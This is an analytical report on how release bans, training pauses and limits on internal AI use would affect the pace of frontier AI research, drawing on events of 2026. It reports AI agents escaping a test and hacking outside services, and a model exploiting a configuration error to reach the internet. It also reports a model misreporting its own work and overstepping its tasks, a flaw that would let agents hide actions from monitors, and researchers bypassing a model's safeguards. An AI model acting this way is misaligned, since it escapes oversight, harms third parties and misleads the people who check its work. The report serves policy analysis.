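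If Anthropic had to save cash, it could give up a substantial part of its compute within months, long before its multi-year contracts ended. It spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on compute under short-term commitments. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives the growth in compute costs over nine months, which implies total compute spending of about $9.8 billion in that quarter. Short-term contracts therefore made up about half of the spending, but less than half of the chips, because they cost more per chip. According to Tom's Hardware, either side can also end the SpaceXAI contract, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Spending on that contract may overlap with the $5.0 billion.

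Builders might also fail to deliver what Anthropic has ordered. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies finance the buildings and chips, relying on Anthropic's promise to pay (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). If a ban made lenders doubt that promise, they could charge more or refuse to lend, and Anthropic warns investors of this risk.

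If nervous lenders lent less, Anthropic's suppliers couldn't easily make up the difference. Broadcom could provide $42 billion of financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Broadcom and Google also bought Anthropic shares in the private sale, so a ban that reduced the value of those shares would hurt two of the companies Anthropic relies on for credit.

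If lenders stayed calm, Anthropic could continue until its reserve ran out. Its commitments imply payments of about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. If all sales stopped at the beginning of October 2026, and salaries and overheads cost roughly $11 billion a year, as in early 2026, the reserve would last until autumn 2028. If sales instead stayed at $81 billion a year, with partner fees and marketing still taking 19%, it would last until about the end of 2030. Both dates would come sooner if salaries rose, as they probably will, or if Anthropic ordered more hardware or had to repay investors.

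### A developer with 100 units of compute

Take a developer that uses 60 units of compute for research and 40 for customers. Its research share lies between OpenAI's in 2025, about half, and Anthropic's in early 2026, at least two thirds. The calculation needs five assumptions:

- The compute used for customers rises and falls in proportion to sales.
- Researchers can use every chip that customers leave free.
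- The developer goes on serving all its remaining customers, so later cuts fall on research.
- Total compute does not change at first, and later falls by a chosen percentage as funding falls.
- Without the restriction, compute would have stayed at 100 units.

A total release ban, which here includes existing models, frees all 40 units for research, raising research compute by two thirds, from 60 units to 100. If lost funding later halves total compute, research has 50 units, a sixth less than before the ban. A lasting cut of that size would make progress only about 1.2 times slower, according to the growth-model formula.

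| Restriction | Sales lost | Later fall in total compute | Research at first | Research later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 60 | 60 |
| Identity check | 5% | 5% | 62 | 57 |
| Sector ban | 15% | 15% | 66 | 51 |
| Sector ban, investors expect stricter rules | 15% | 30% | 66 | 36 |
| Total ban, investors expect it to end | 100% | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Total ban, permanent and in all large markets | 100% | 90% | 100 | 10 |

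As the fourth row shows, a sector ban that frightens investors can leave less for research than a total ban they expect to end, because the developer still needs 34 units to serve its remaining customers. In practice, the developer would probably raise prices or turn away its least profitable customers to protect research.

A total ban on deployment leaves researchers with more compute than before as long as the developer can still afford to run more than 60% of its chips. The threshold is higher and the initial gain smaller for a developer that spends a larger share on research, as Anthropic does.

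The second assumption is fairly realistic for Anthropic, which manages its compute as one shared pool and has built software that assigns work to different kinds of chips. Chips spread across many sites may still be unsuitable for a single very large training run, but they would work for experiments and automated researchers. A developer short of cash might prefer to rent its idle chips to other companies if its contracts allow it, which would reduce the gain to research.

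The last assumption is wrong, because compute has been growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. Suppose instead that compute doubles every year without a ban, and that with a ban, everything ordered for the next 18 months still arrives but nothing arrives after that.

| Time since the total ban began | Research compute without the ban | Research compute with the ban |
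|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 100 |
| 18 months | 170 | 283 |
| 2 years | 240 | 283 |
| 3 years | 480 | 283 |
| 4 years | 960 | 283 |

For about two years and three months, researchers under the ban have more compute than they would have had without it. Their cumulative compute since the start stays higher for about three years and four months, or about two and a half years if the developer also has to give up half its chips after 18 months. A capability two years away could therefore arrive internally sooner than it would have without the ban, while one five years away would arrive later.

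### Whether lost sales would starve the frontier

A common claim is that deployment rules barely slow frontier progress. The company accounts support this for identity checks and narrow sector bans on a fast-growing developer. Epoch AI gives another reason: even if total compute grew more slowly, developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share. That would protect the largest runs but leave less compute for experiments or customers.

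But the claim is too strong for broad, lasting restrictions. Anthropic's yearly commitments will soon exceed its present sales, and the company says it must expand revenue rapidly to meet them. Even a rule that only stopped sales from growing would eventually force it to raise more money or give up compute. However, Anthropic could put off that choice for several years, and a total ban would probably speed up its research in the first year.

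The opposite claim, that deployment rules would leave frontier research short of money, holds only if three conditions are all met. Investors have to believe that the restriction will last, it has to cover most large markets, and no leading developer can have another source of money. Google, unlike Anthropic, does have another source, so the third condition fails. If Google kept up with the frontier, it could keep advancing it after its competitors ran short of cash, though it might see less reason to spend so much on models it couldn't sell.

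Lost sales could reach the research budget sooner than these calculations suggest if lenders cut back. A developer with plenty of cash could still lose data centres because its partners could not borrow. The autumn 2026 sell-off in technology shares shows that lenders and shareholders can become cautious even without a restriction, but it didn't stop Anthropic from raising record sums.

### Training moratoria and expected sales

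A training moratorium would probably increase sales at first. In the worked example, a moratorium that stopped all research but left existing models on sale would raise the compute available to customers from 40 units to 100. Anthropic already has more demand than it can serve, though it would have to lower prices to attract enough customers to use all the extra compute.

Expected future sales could still fall. A company worth more than 18 times its yearly sales needs years of growth to justify its price, and much of that growth would have to come from better models. Zvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't. A moratorium on everyone would remove both the expected gains and the threat from domestic rivals. Investors who expected it to last would have little reason to fund new chips for research.

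Their response would affect progress after the moratorium ended, because in Gan's model developers make up for missed research only if compute keeps growing during the pause. Hardware already on order would keep compute growing through a short moratorium, but a long one could outlast those orders, and developers would then make up for less of the missed research.

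## What a release ban leaves running inside the developer

Lost sales would take years to reduce a developer's research. In the meantime, a ban that covers only release lets the developer keep training models and using them internally. Its staff can use each new model to do research and run more experiments, then train a stronger model with the methods they find, all without outside customers. How much this feedback loop matters depends on how much research AI models already do and how much that work speeds up progress.

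### How much of the research AI models do

Nearly all the figures come from the developers. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research its model Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without any human). At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

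Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and no measured area had reached AL5.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a human worked, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours,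 and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that engineers now submit about five times as many code changes as they did six months earlier, though the report it describes warns that more code isn't necessarily better.

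People have become the bottleneck at Anthropic, where Claude produces code faster than staff can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The article cites Amdahl's law, which holds that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI made 80% of research work ten times faster and the other 20% stayed the same, research overall would be only about 3.6 times faster. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Chips freed by a release ban would therefore speed up research less today than they would once agents needed less supervision.

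### How strong the loop is

The best outside estimate comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to staff, results from unreleased models, and information about training and compute. *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its wider range, which allows for more sources of error, was 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and did not think growth in compute explained it.

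Some employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The measured pace is much lower, which is consistent with people still slowing the work. Even the 1.9 figure may be too high, because METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

On these figures, Anthropic would progress at about 1.2 times its old pace if it stopped using AI for research. A rule prohibiting that use would therefore slow the company by a factor of about 1.6, and a year under the rule would delay its later models by about four and a half months. A release ban causes none of this delay. If AI came to make research four times as fast as it would be without it, a year's prohibition on internal use would delay later models by nine months. The more AI speeds up research, the more of the possible delay a government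 gives up by restricting only release.

The loop might keep speeding up progress without more chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With training compute fixed, each additional point requires methods that are about 15% more efficient. Because ideas get harder to find, a developer needs about 15% more research effort per point to maintain its pace. The loop sustains itself if each point also makes the developer's research at least 15% more productive.

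Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. To reach 15% a point, the total gain would have to be more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but they expect each point to add more in future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

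*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The effect of an improvement fades over successive generations of models if the number is below one and grows if it is above one. In the paper's simplest model, a developer can raise its basic research productivity and progress faster without changing this number. The extra chips from a release ban could likewise speed up research without making the loop self-sustaining.

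Even below the threshold, the loop would soften the effect of lost revenue. Suppose a long release ban eventually left a developer unable to add chips or staff. Without feedback from AI, methods that had been improving threefold a year would improve at half that rate after about eleven months. Under that growth law and the estimates from Cunningham and colleagues, feedback would delay this halving to a little over two years if each point adds 9% to research effort, or to about 15 months if the engineers' true gain was twofold. At about 15% a point, the rate would not fall at all.

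Overall progress would slow sooner than these figures suggest, because training compute would also have stopped growing. Automated researchers need chips too, so a strong loop protects a developer much better from a shortage of new chips than from losing the chips it already has.

### What customers provide besides money

A developer also learns from its customers how people use its models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's coding tool and programming interface, and found, among other things, that the coding tool was working on its own for longer. A developer under a release ban could study only how its own staff used its models.

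There is very little public evidence on how much developers train on customers' conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found few estimates of what developers spend on training data, and they give none for the share that comes from customers. The AI Futures Project's ban on training on customer data, part of its rule on compute shares, suggests that the group considers the data a useful substitute for research compute, but this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

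Developers can replace some of this data. They increasingly train models in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with scored results, and Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help design future environments. Internal use also produces a lot of data. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Their sessions cover research and engineering, the skills that matter most for building the next model, but probably contain little about treating patients or running a warehouse.

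A release ban might therefore slow progress in some capabilities but not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. Under a long ban, internal models could keep getting better at AI research while falling behind at work that developers know about mainly through their customers.

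Developers would also receive fewer reports of failures. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite thorough testing, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*. Reports like these mostly help a developer make its models safer and more reliable. Without them, research would slow only if the same faults made the models less useful to the developer's own staff, who would then probably find those faults on their own.

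The effect of a release ban on commercial pressure is harder to assess. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that developers have strong incentives to get their systems adopted across the economy, and that internal use cannot bypass most real-world bottlenecks. This is a good reason to doubt that a model kept in-house could transform the economy, but a weaker reason to expect AI research to stall, because recursive self-improvement requires no users beyond the developer's staff. A ban on every developer would end the race to sell the best product, but each company would still want to have the strongest model when the ban ended.

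### The case for acting before development

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues that governments should decide which systems are too risky to build and require safety guarantees before development starts. Like Anderljung and colleagues, it worries that someone can steal a model before its release, and it notes that a model can also leak, as Meta's LLaMA did. Removing a model's safeguards can cost as little as $200. A sufficiently advanced model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do.

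These arguments are about safety, but they are also relevant to the pace of progress. A developer that is refused permission to release a model can still use it for research, but if it had been refused permission to train the model, it would have to keep using the previous one.

The usual objection is that inspectors can't easily see what happens inside a company, because the evidence of internal use is in the developer's own records, while anyone can tell whether a model is on sale. METR's experience at Anthropic supports the objection. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the study, and it cut most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, to protect details that could help other developers. METR warned that readers would have to trust its judgment more than usual.

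Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because the staff survey had a small sample and its questions were not detailed enough. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

A government could demand far more access than a company grants voluntarily, but it would still find limits on training easier to check than limits on internal use. Large training runs need chips that inspectors can count and electricity they can measure. To find out whether an engineer used a particular model to design an experiment, inspectors would have to read the company's logs.

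### AI research with older models

The AI Futures Project's proposal directly targets the loop in which AI models help develop their successors. It would allow developers to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Developers could still train models of any size and sell them immediately.

If the rule had applied in August 2026, Anthropic's researchers could have used only models that finished training by November 2025. In February 2026, Claude still led less than 1% of their work. Better tools and more experience would have let the researchers do somewhat more with the older models, but they would have lost much of the help they were getting.

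The stronger the loop, the more such a rule slows research, because each point on the capabilities index is more valuable and models improve more in nine months. The table shows the factor by which research effort would fall if the developer used nine-month-old models instead of the newest ones.

| Research gain per index point | Models gain one point a month | Models gain two points a month |
|---|---|---|
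| 2% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 9% | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 12.4 |

These are the initial effects. As progress slowed, nine-month-old models would be closer to the newest ones, and research effort would partly recover. If the self-improvement loop is weak, the rule would slow research only a little, so the AI Futures Project thinks people who doubt rapid self-improvement could accept the rule.

A mathematical argument supports the same conclusion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. The nine-month rule would keep the generation time at nine months or longer, at least for improvements that depend on AI researchers, though progress could still be fast.

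A compute cap takes away chips whether or not AI does any of the research, so unlike the nine-month rule, it would slow a developer that relied entirely on human researchers. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the nine-month rule allows faster progress than the project's compute minimums at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. A regulator who mainly wanted more time just before the most powerful systems are built might therefore prefer the nine-month rule.

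The nine-month rule is close to the reverse of a release licence, which lets the developer's researchers use a new model while the public waits. The rule makes the researchers wait but lets customers use the model, so the developer keeps its revenue and can go on buying chips. Those chips would offset part of the slowdown.

Enforcement would be the hard part, because auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some trial and error. Ideally, the project would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Anthropic already runs every action of its internal agents through an automatic monitor, and people examine about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week. Auditors could use similar records, but they would need to sort ordinary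 work by purpose rather than spot dangerous behaviour.

The rule would also need to specify whether updating a model restarts the nine months. If updates don't restart the period, a developer could keep training an old model on the outputs of a new one until the two were nearly equal. If they do, fixing a minor fault could prevent researchers from using that model for nine months, so they might leave the fault alone.

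## Models withdrawn and training paused in 2026

In 2026 the US government took two models off the market for almost three weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly paused parts of their own training. These interruptions are the closest thing to real trials of restricting deployment and restricting training. Several involved reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises on scored tasks.

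| Interruption | Who decided | What stopped | How long | What continued | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | Foreign nationals' access by law, all users' access in practice | 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic's other models | Stricter filters, more government testing |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | General release | About 12 days from 26 June | Use by selected partners | Clearance for a broad launch |
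| OpenAI's RL training | OpenAI | RL on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Smaller training runs, customer products | Tighter isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest RL run | OpenAI | One planned run for later versions of Astra | Until 28 August | Smaller runs and tests | Restart under new security rules |
| Anthropic's RL environments | Anthropic | Higher-risk practice environments | Several weeks in summer | Other training | Disclosure on 31 August |
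| OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | RL training and internal use | 11 days, to 1 October | Security tests by AI agents | Software patches, no internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Release planned for October | Indefinite | Earlier models | No new date found |
| Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks, November to January | Smaller-scale research, product releases | Possible extension in January |

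### How a nationality rule shut out everyone

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. It cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

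American customers could legally have kept using the models, but the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The company therefore switched off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

If Anthropic had already been checking users' identities and recording their nationality, only foreigners would have lost access. Such a check loses a developer few sales, but it makes a later, harsher rule much easier to apply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to verify users' identities.

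The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it limited internal use as well as sales. Anthropic hasn't published how many of its researchers lost access, or whether its American staff kept using the models. The loss was probably small over those 18 days, because anyone barred from Fable could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. A lasting rule like this could slow research considerably at a company with many foreign researchers, even if its sales didn't fall.

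The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, a government can withdraw a leading model over a fairly minor finding, and might do so repeatedly after a disaster.

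On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes the product slightly less useful to customers than before.

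### Sales and releases after the suspension

Anthropic's revenue was $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) puts first-half revenue at $16.3 billion, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Quarterly revenue growth therefore slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

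The suspension is an unlikely cause. All 18 days fell in the second quarter, when sales more than doubled, and Fable was available throughout the third. Besides competition from other models, Zvi mentions a possible seasonal dip and customers' objections to Fable's data rules. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, and admits that this has hurt it somewhat with customers. This permanent safeguard may have reduced sales more than the suspension did.

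The direct loss would be hard to see in Anthropic's revenue, which averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If Fable would have brought in a tenth of that, and none of its users switched to another Claude model, Anthropic would have lost roughly $230 million over the 18 days, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. Many users surely did switch, since Fable had been on sale for only three days and few businesses could have depended on it yet.

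The suspension could still have done lasting harm if it made customers wary of relying on Anthropic. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue, cause disruption and damage its reputation. But Anthropic's record share sale five months later shows that the suspension didn't cut off its funding.

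Anthropic also kept releasing new models, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. These dates can't show whether the releases would have come earlier without the suspension. Anthropic did have to assign staff to the new filter and to two weeks of talks with the government, and it promised the government a significant amount of compute for testing and research.

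The events of June also don't show whether a release ban speeds up research by freeing chips, because users who moved from Fable to Opus still needed chips and Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. Testing that effect would require a ban on most of a company's models.

Users adapted quickly when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose.

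The same economists later studied more than 36,000 programmers and found more mixed results. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Neither study measured AI research, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was far less useful for programming than the models of 2026. The evidence of circumvention is still relevant, however. Determined users can get around a block in one country because the service still runs elsewhere, but nobody could get around the Fable suspension because Anthropic had turned the model off everywhere.

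### Releases held back by request or by choice

On 26 June, OpenAI began a limited launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and officials approved the partial return of Mythos 5. Both decisions let selected organisations use a model that the public could not. For GPT-5.6, this lasted about 12 days.

Anthropic held back a model for much longer without being ordered to. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had kept Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to techtrenches.dev. This is one of the few estimates from a developer of what it lost by delaying a release. But a lead is relative to competitors, so Anthropic can lose one because its rivals catch up, even if the most capable model in existence arrives no later than it otherwise would have.

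OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra voluntarily, announcing on 28 September that it would not release the model in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

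OpenAI still had the model after cancelling its release, and could train the same base model further to correct the faults. Most of the compute it had spent would then still be useful. The faults may have set back OpenAI's research more than the cancelled release did. A model that misreports its own work is less useful for research, because people have to check everything it does.

### OpenAI's two pauses

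In July OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. In response, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

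OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training, other research and customer products continued.

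A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI decided that Astra, the model it was preparing for release, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI voluntarily told the government that it planned to delay the release, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Many training and evaluation jobs that used Astra then had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so capabilities research probably waited longest.

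OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it does not give the length of the delays in weeks. It says the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors.

The permanent monitoring could delay progress more than the pause itself. If half of OpenAI's research compute goes to activity that it did not monitor before, the new monitoring would need extra compute equal to about a tenth of what research uses. With a fixed stock of chips, that would leave about 9% less compute for research, which gives a slowdown factor of about 1.08 under the growth-model formula. Over a year, later models would fall almost four weeks behind, about twice the length of the RL pause. The share of one half is only an assumption, however, and OpenAI may find ways to monitor with less compute.

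In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, which implies it began around 20 September.

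In September, OpenAI paused both RL training and internal inference with its frontier models, so its researchers temporarily lost the models' help. This pause was shorter than the earlier one but is a better test of a broad moratorium. During it, OpenAI still had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and the agents found several previously unknown software flaws.

### Anthropic's delays

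Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet. The company's post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, says it paused higher-risk environments for several weeks. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that Anthropic had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety measures were followed.

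The longest training delay began in November. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and its work on alignment (making models behave as intended). Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no incident prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable but argues for slowing down.

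Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its competitors, so Zvi was too pessimistic in concluding from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month.

Amodei considers a six-week pause very substantial when leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The next model's capabilities may be delayed by less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research has continued and Amodei acknowledges that it will make up for part of the delay (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

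A delayed training run makes up more of the lost time when training methods improve faster. If methods become three to six times as efficient each year, a run that starts six weeks later uses methods that are 13% to 23% more efficient. Anthropic is probably gaining less than that, because it has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others.

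Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

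The voluntary 14-day wait works like the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule but is far weaker. If a new model speeds up research by a fifth, waiting 14 days to use it delays later work by about 2.3 days, and waiting the 60 to 90 days in the proposed law delays it by 10 to 15 days. If a new model arrives every three months, a developer loses less than 3% of its time under the voluntary wait and 11% to 17% under the proposed law. These losses would grow as new models did more of the research.

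Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day it announced these measures. This is weak evidence that investors don't mind a short training delay, because a major index was adding the company that same day, which forces some funds to buy. Investors had also known about the delay since October.

### Why the delays don't show up in the data

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores, has recently risen by about 15 points a year at the frontier. Multiplying that rate by the length of each interruption gives the most progress that could have been lost, assuming the developer stopped completely and nobody else advanced the frontier.

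| Length of a complete stop | Progress lost, in index points |
|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI, September) | 0.5 |
| 2 weeks (OpenAI, summer) | 0.6 |
| 18 days (Fable and Mythos) | 0.7 |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic, from November) | 1.7 |

Epoch AI re-estimates the index as new results come in, which can shift an existing model's score by up to a point. A pause that stopped progress completely would therefore have to last more than 24 days before its effect was larger than these revisions, or about seven weeks if it only halved progress.

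Irregular release dates also hide small delays. The public frontier moves only when a company releases a better model, and the gap between releases varies by weeks for ordinary reasons. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 seven weeks apart in the autumn, and at the average rate the frontier advances about two points in that time. If a pause had delayed either release by two weeks, nobody outside the company could have told the delay from normal scheduling.

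METR's study of Anthropic has a similar limit. A complete two-week stop would lower the average pace over a year by about 4%, for example from METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace to 1.83. An effect of that size is too small to detect given the study's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The six-week delay should be easier to detect, but any effect will appear only when Anthropic releases the model in 2027, because pretraining comes early in a model's development. By then, other changes at the company may have offset the delay or made it worse. The hold on Mythos from February to June was long enough to matter on the index, where four months of progress is about five points. But the hold applied to release, so it is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's internal models improved.

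Each decision also applied to only one company while its rivals carried on, so the effect on the frontier depended on whether that company was ahead and by how much. Outsiders can't tell who was ahead in August or September, because not all developers publish the capabilities of their unreleased models.

The training pauses were voluntary, too. A company that pauses by choice can pick a convenient time and exempt the work it values most, while a regulator might allow neither. The pauses' small visible effect is therefore weak evidence that a compulsory moratorium would do little. The Fable suspension was compulsory, but it applied to two products of a company that had others to sell, so it is equally weak evidence about a general release ban.

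### Stopping, restarting and checking

Developers stopped quickly in every case with a known start. Anthropic withdrew Fable on the day the directive arrived, and OpenAI restricted its research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face incident. A government that orders a halt after a disaster need not expect a long technical delay before a developer can comply.

Restarting took much longer. Anthropic needed a new filter and 18 days of discussion to get two finished models back on sale. OpenAI had to examine its research work piece by piece, and some runs were still paused after its largest one had restarted. Work may therefore stop for longer than a legal time limit specifies. If a 45-day emergency order under the FRONTIER Act came with new security requirements, a developer could need further weeks to rebuild its systems.

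The nationality rule affected American customers as well as the foreigners it targeted, and OpenAI's security rules for dangerous agents also delayed ordinary experiments that ran code. Both restrictions spread beyond their targets because the companies couldn't quickly separate the risky activity from the rest. Better records of who uses a model and what each experiment can access would make future restrictions narrower, and they would probably delay research less.

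Training pauses were also harder for the public to observe than model withdrawals. Fable's users noticed at once that it was gone, but OpenAI disclosed only on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. It still argues that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

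Even a company's own monitoring can miss what its AI agents do. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. An inspector who relied on company logs to enforce a training moratorium would face the same kind of gap.

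## Studies of regulation and research in other industries

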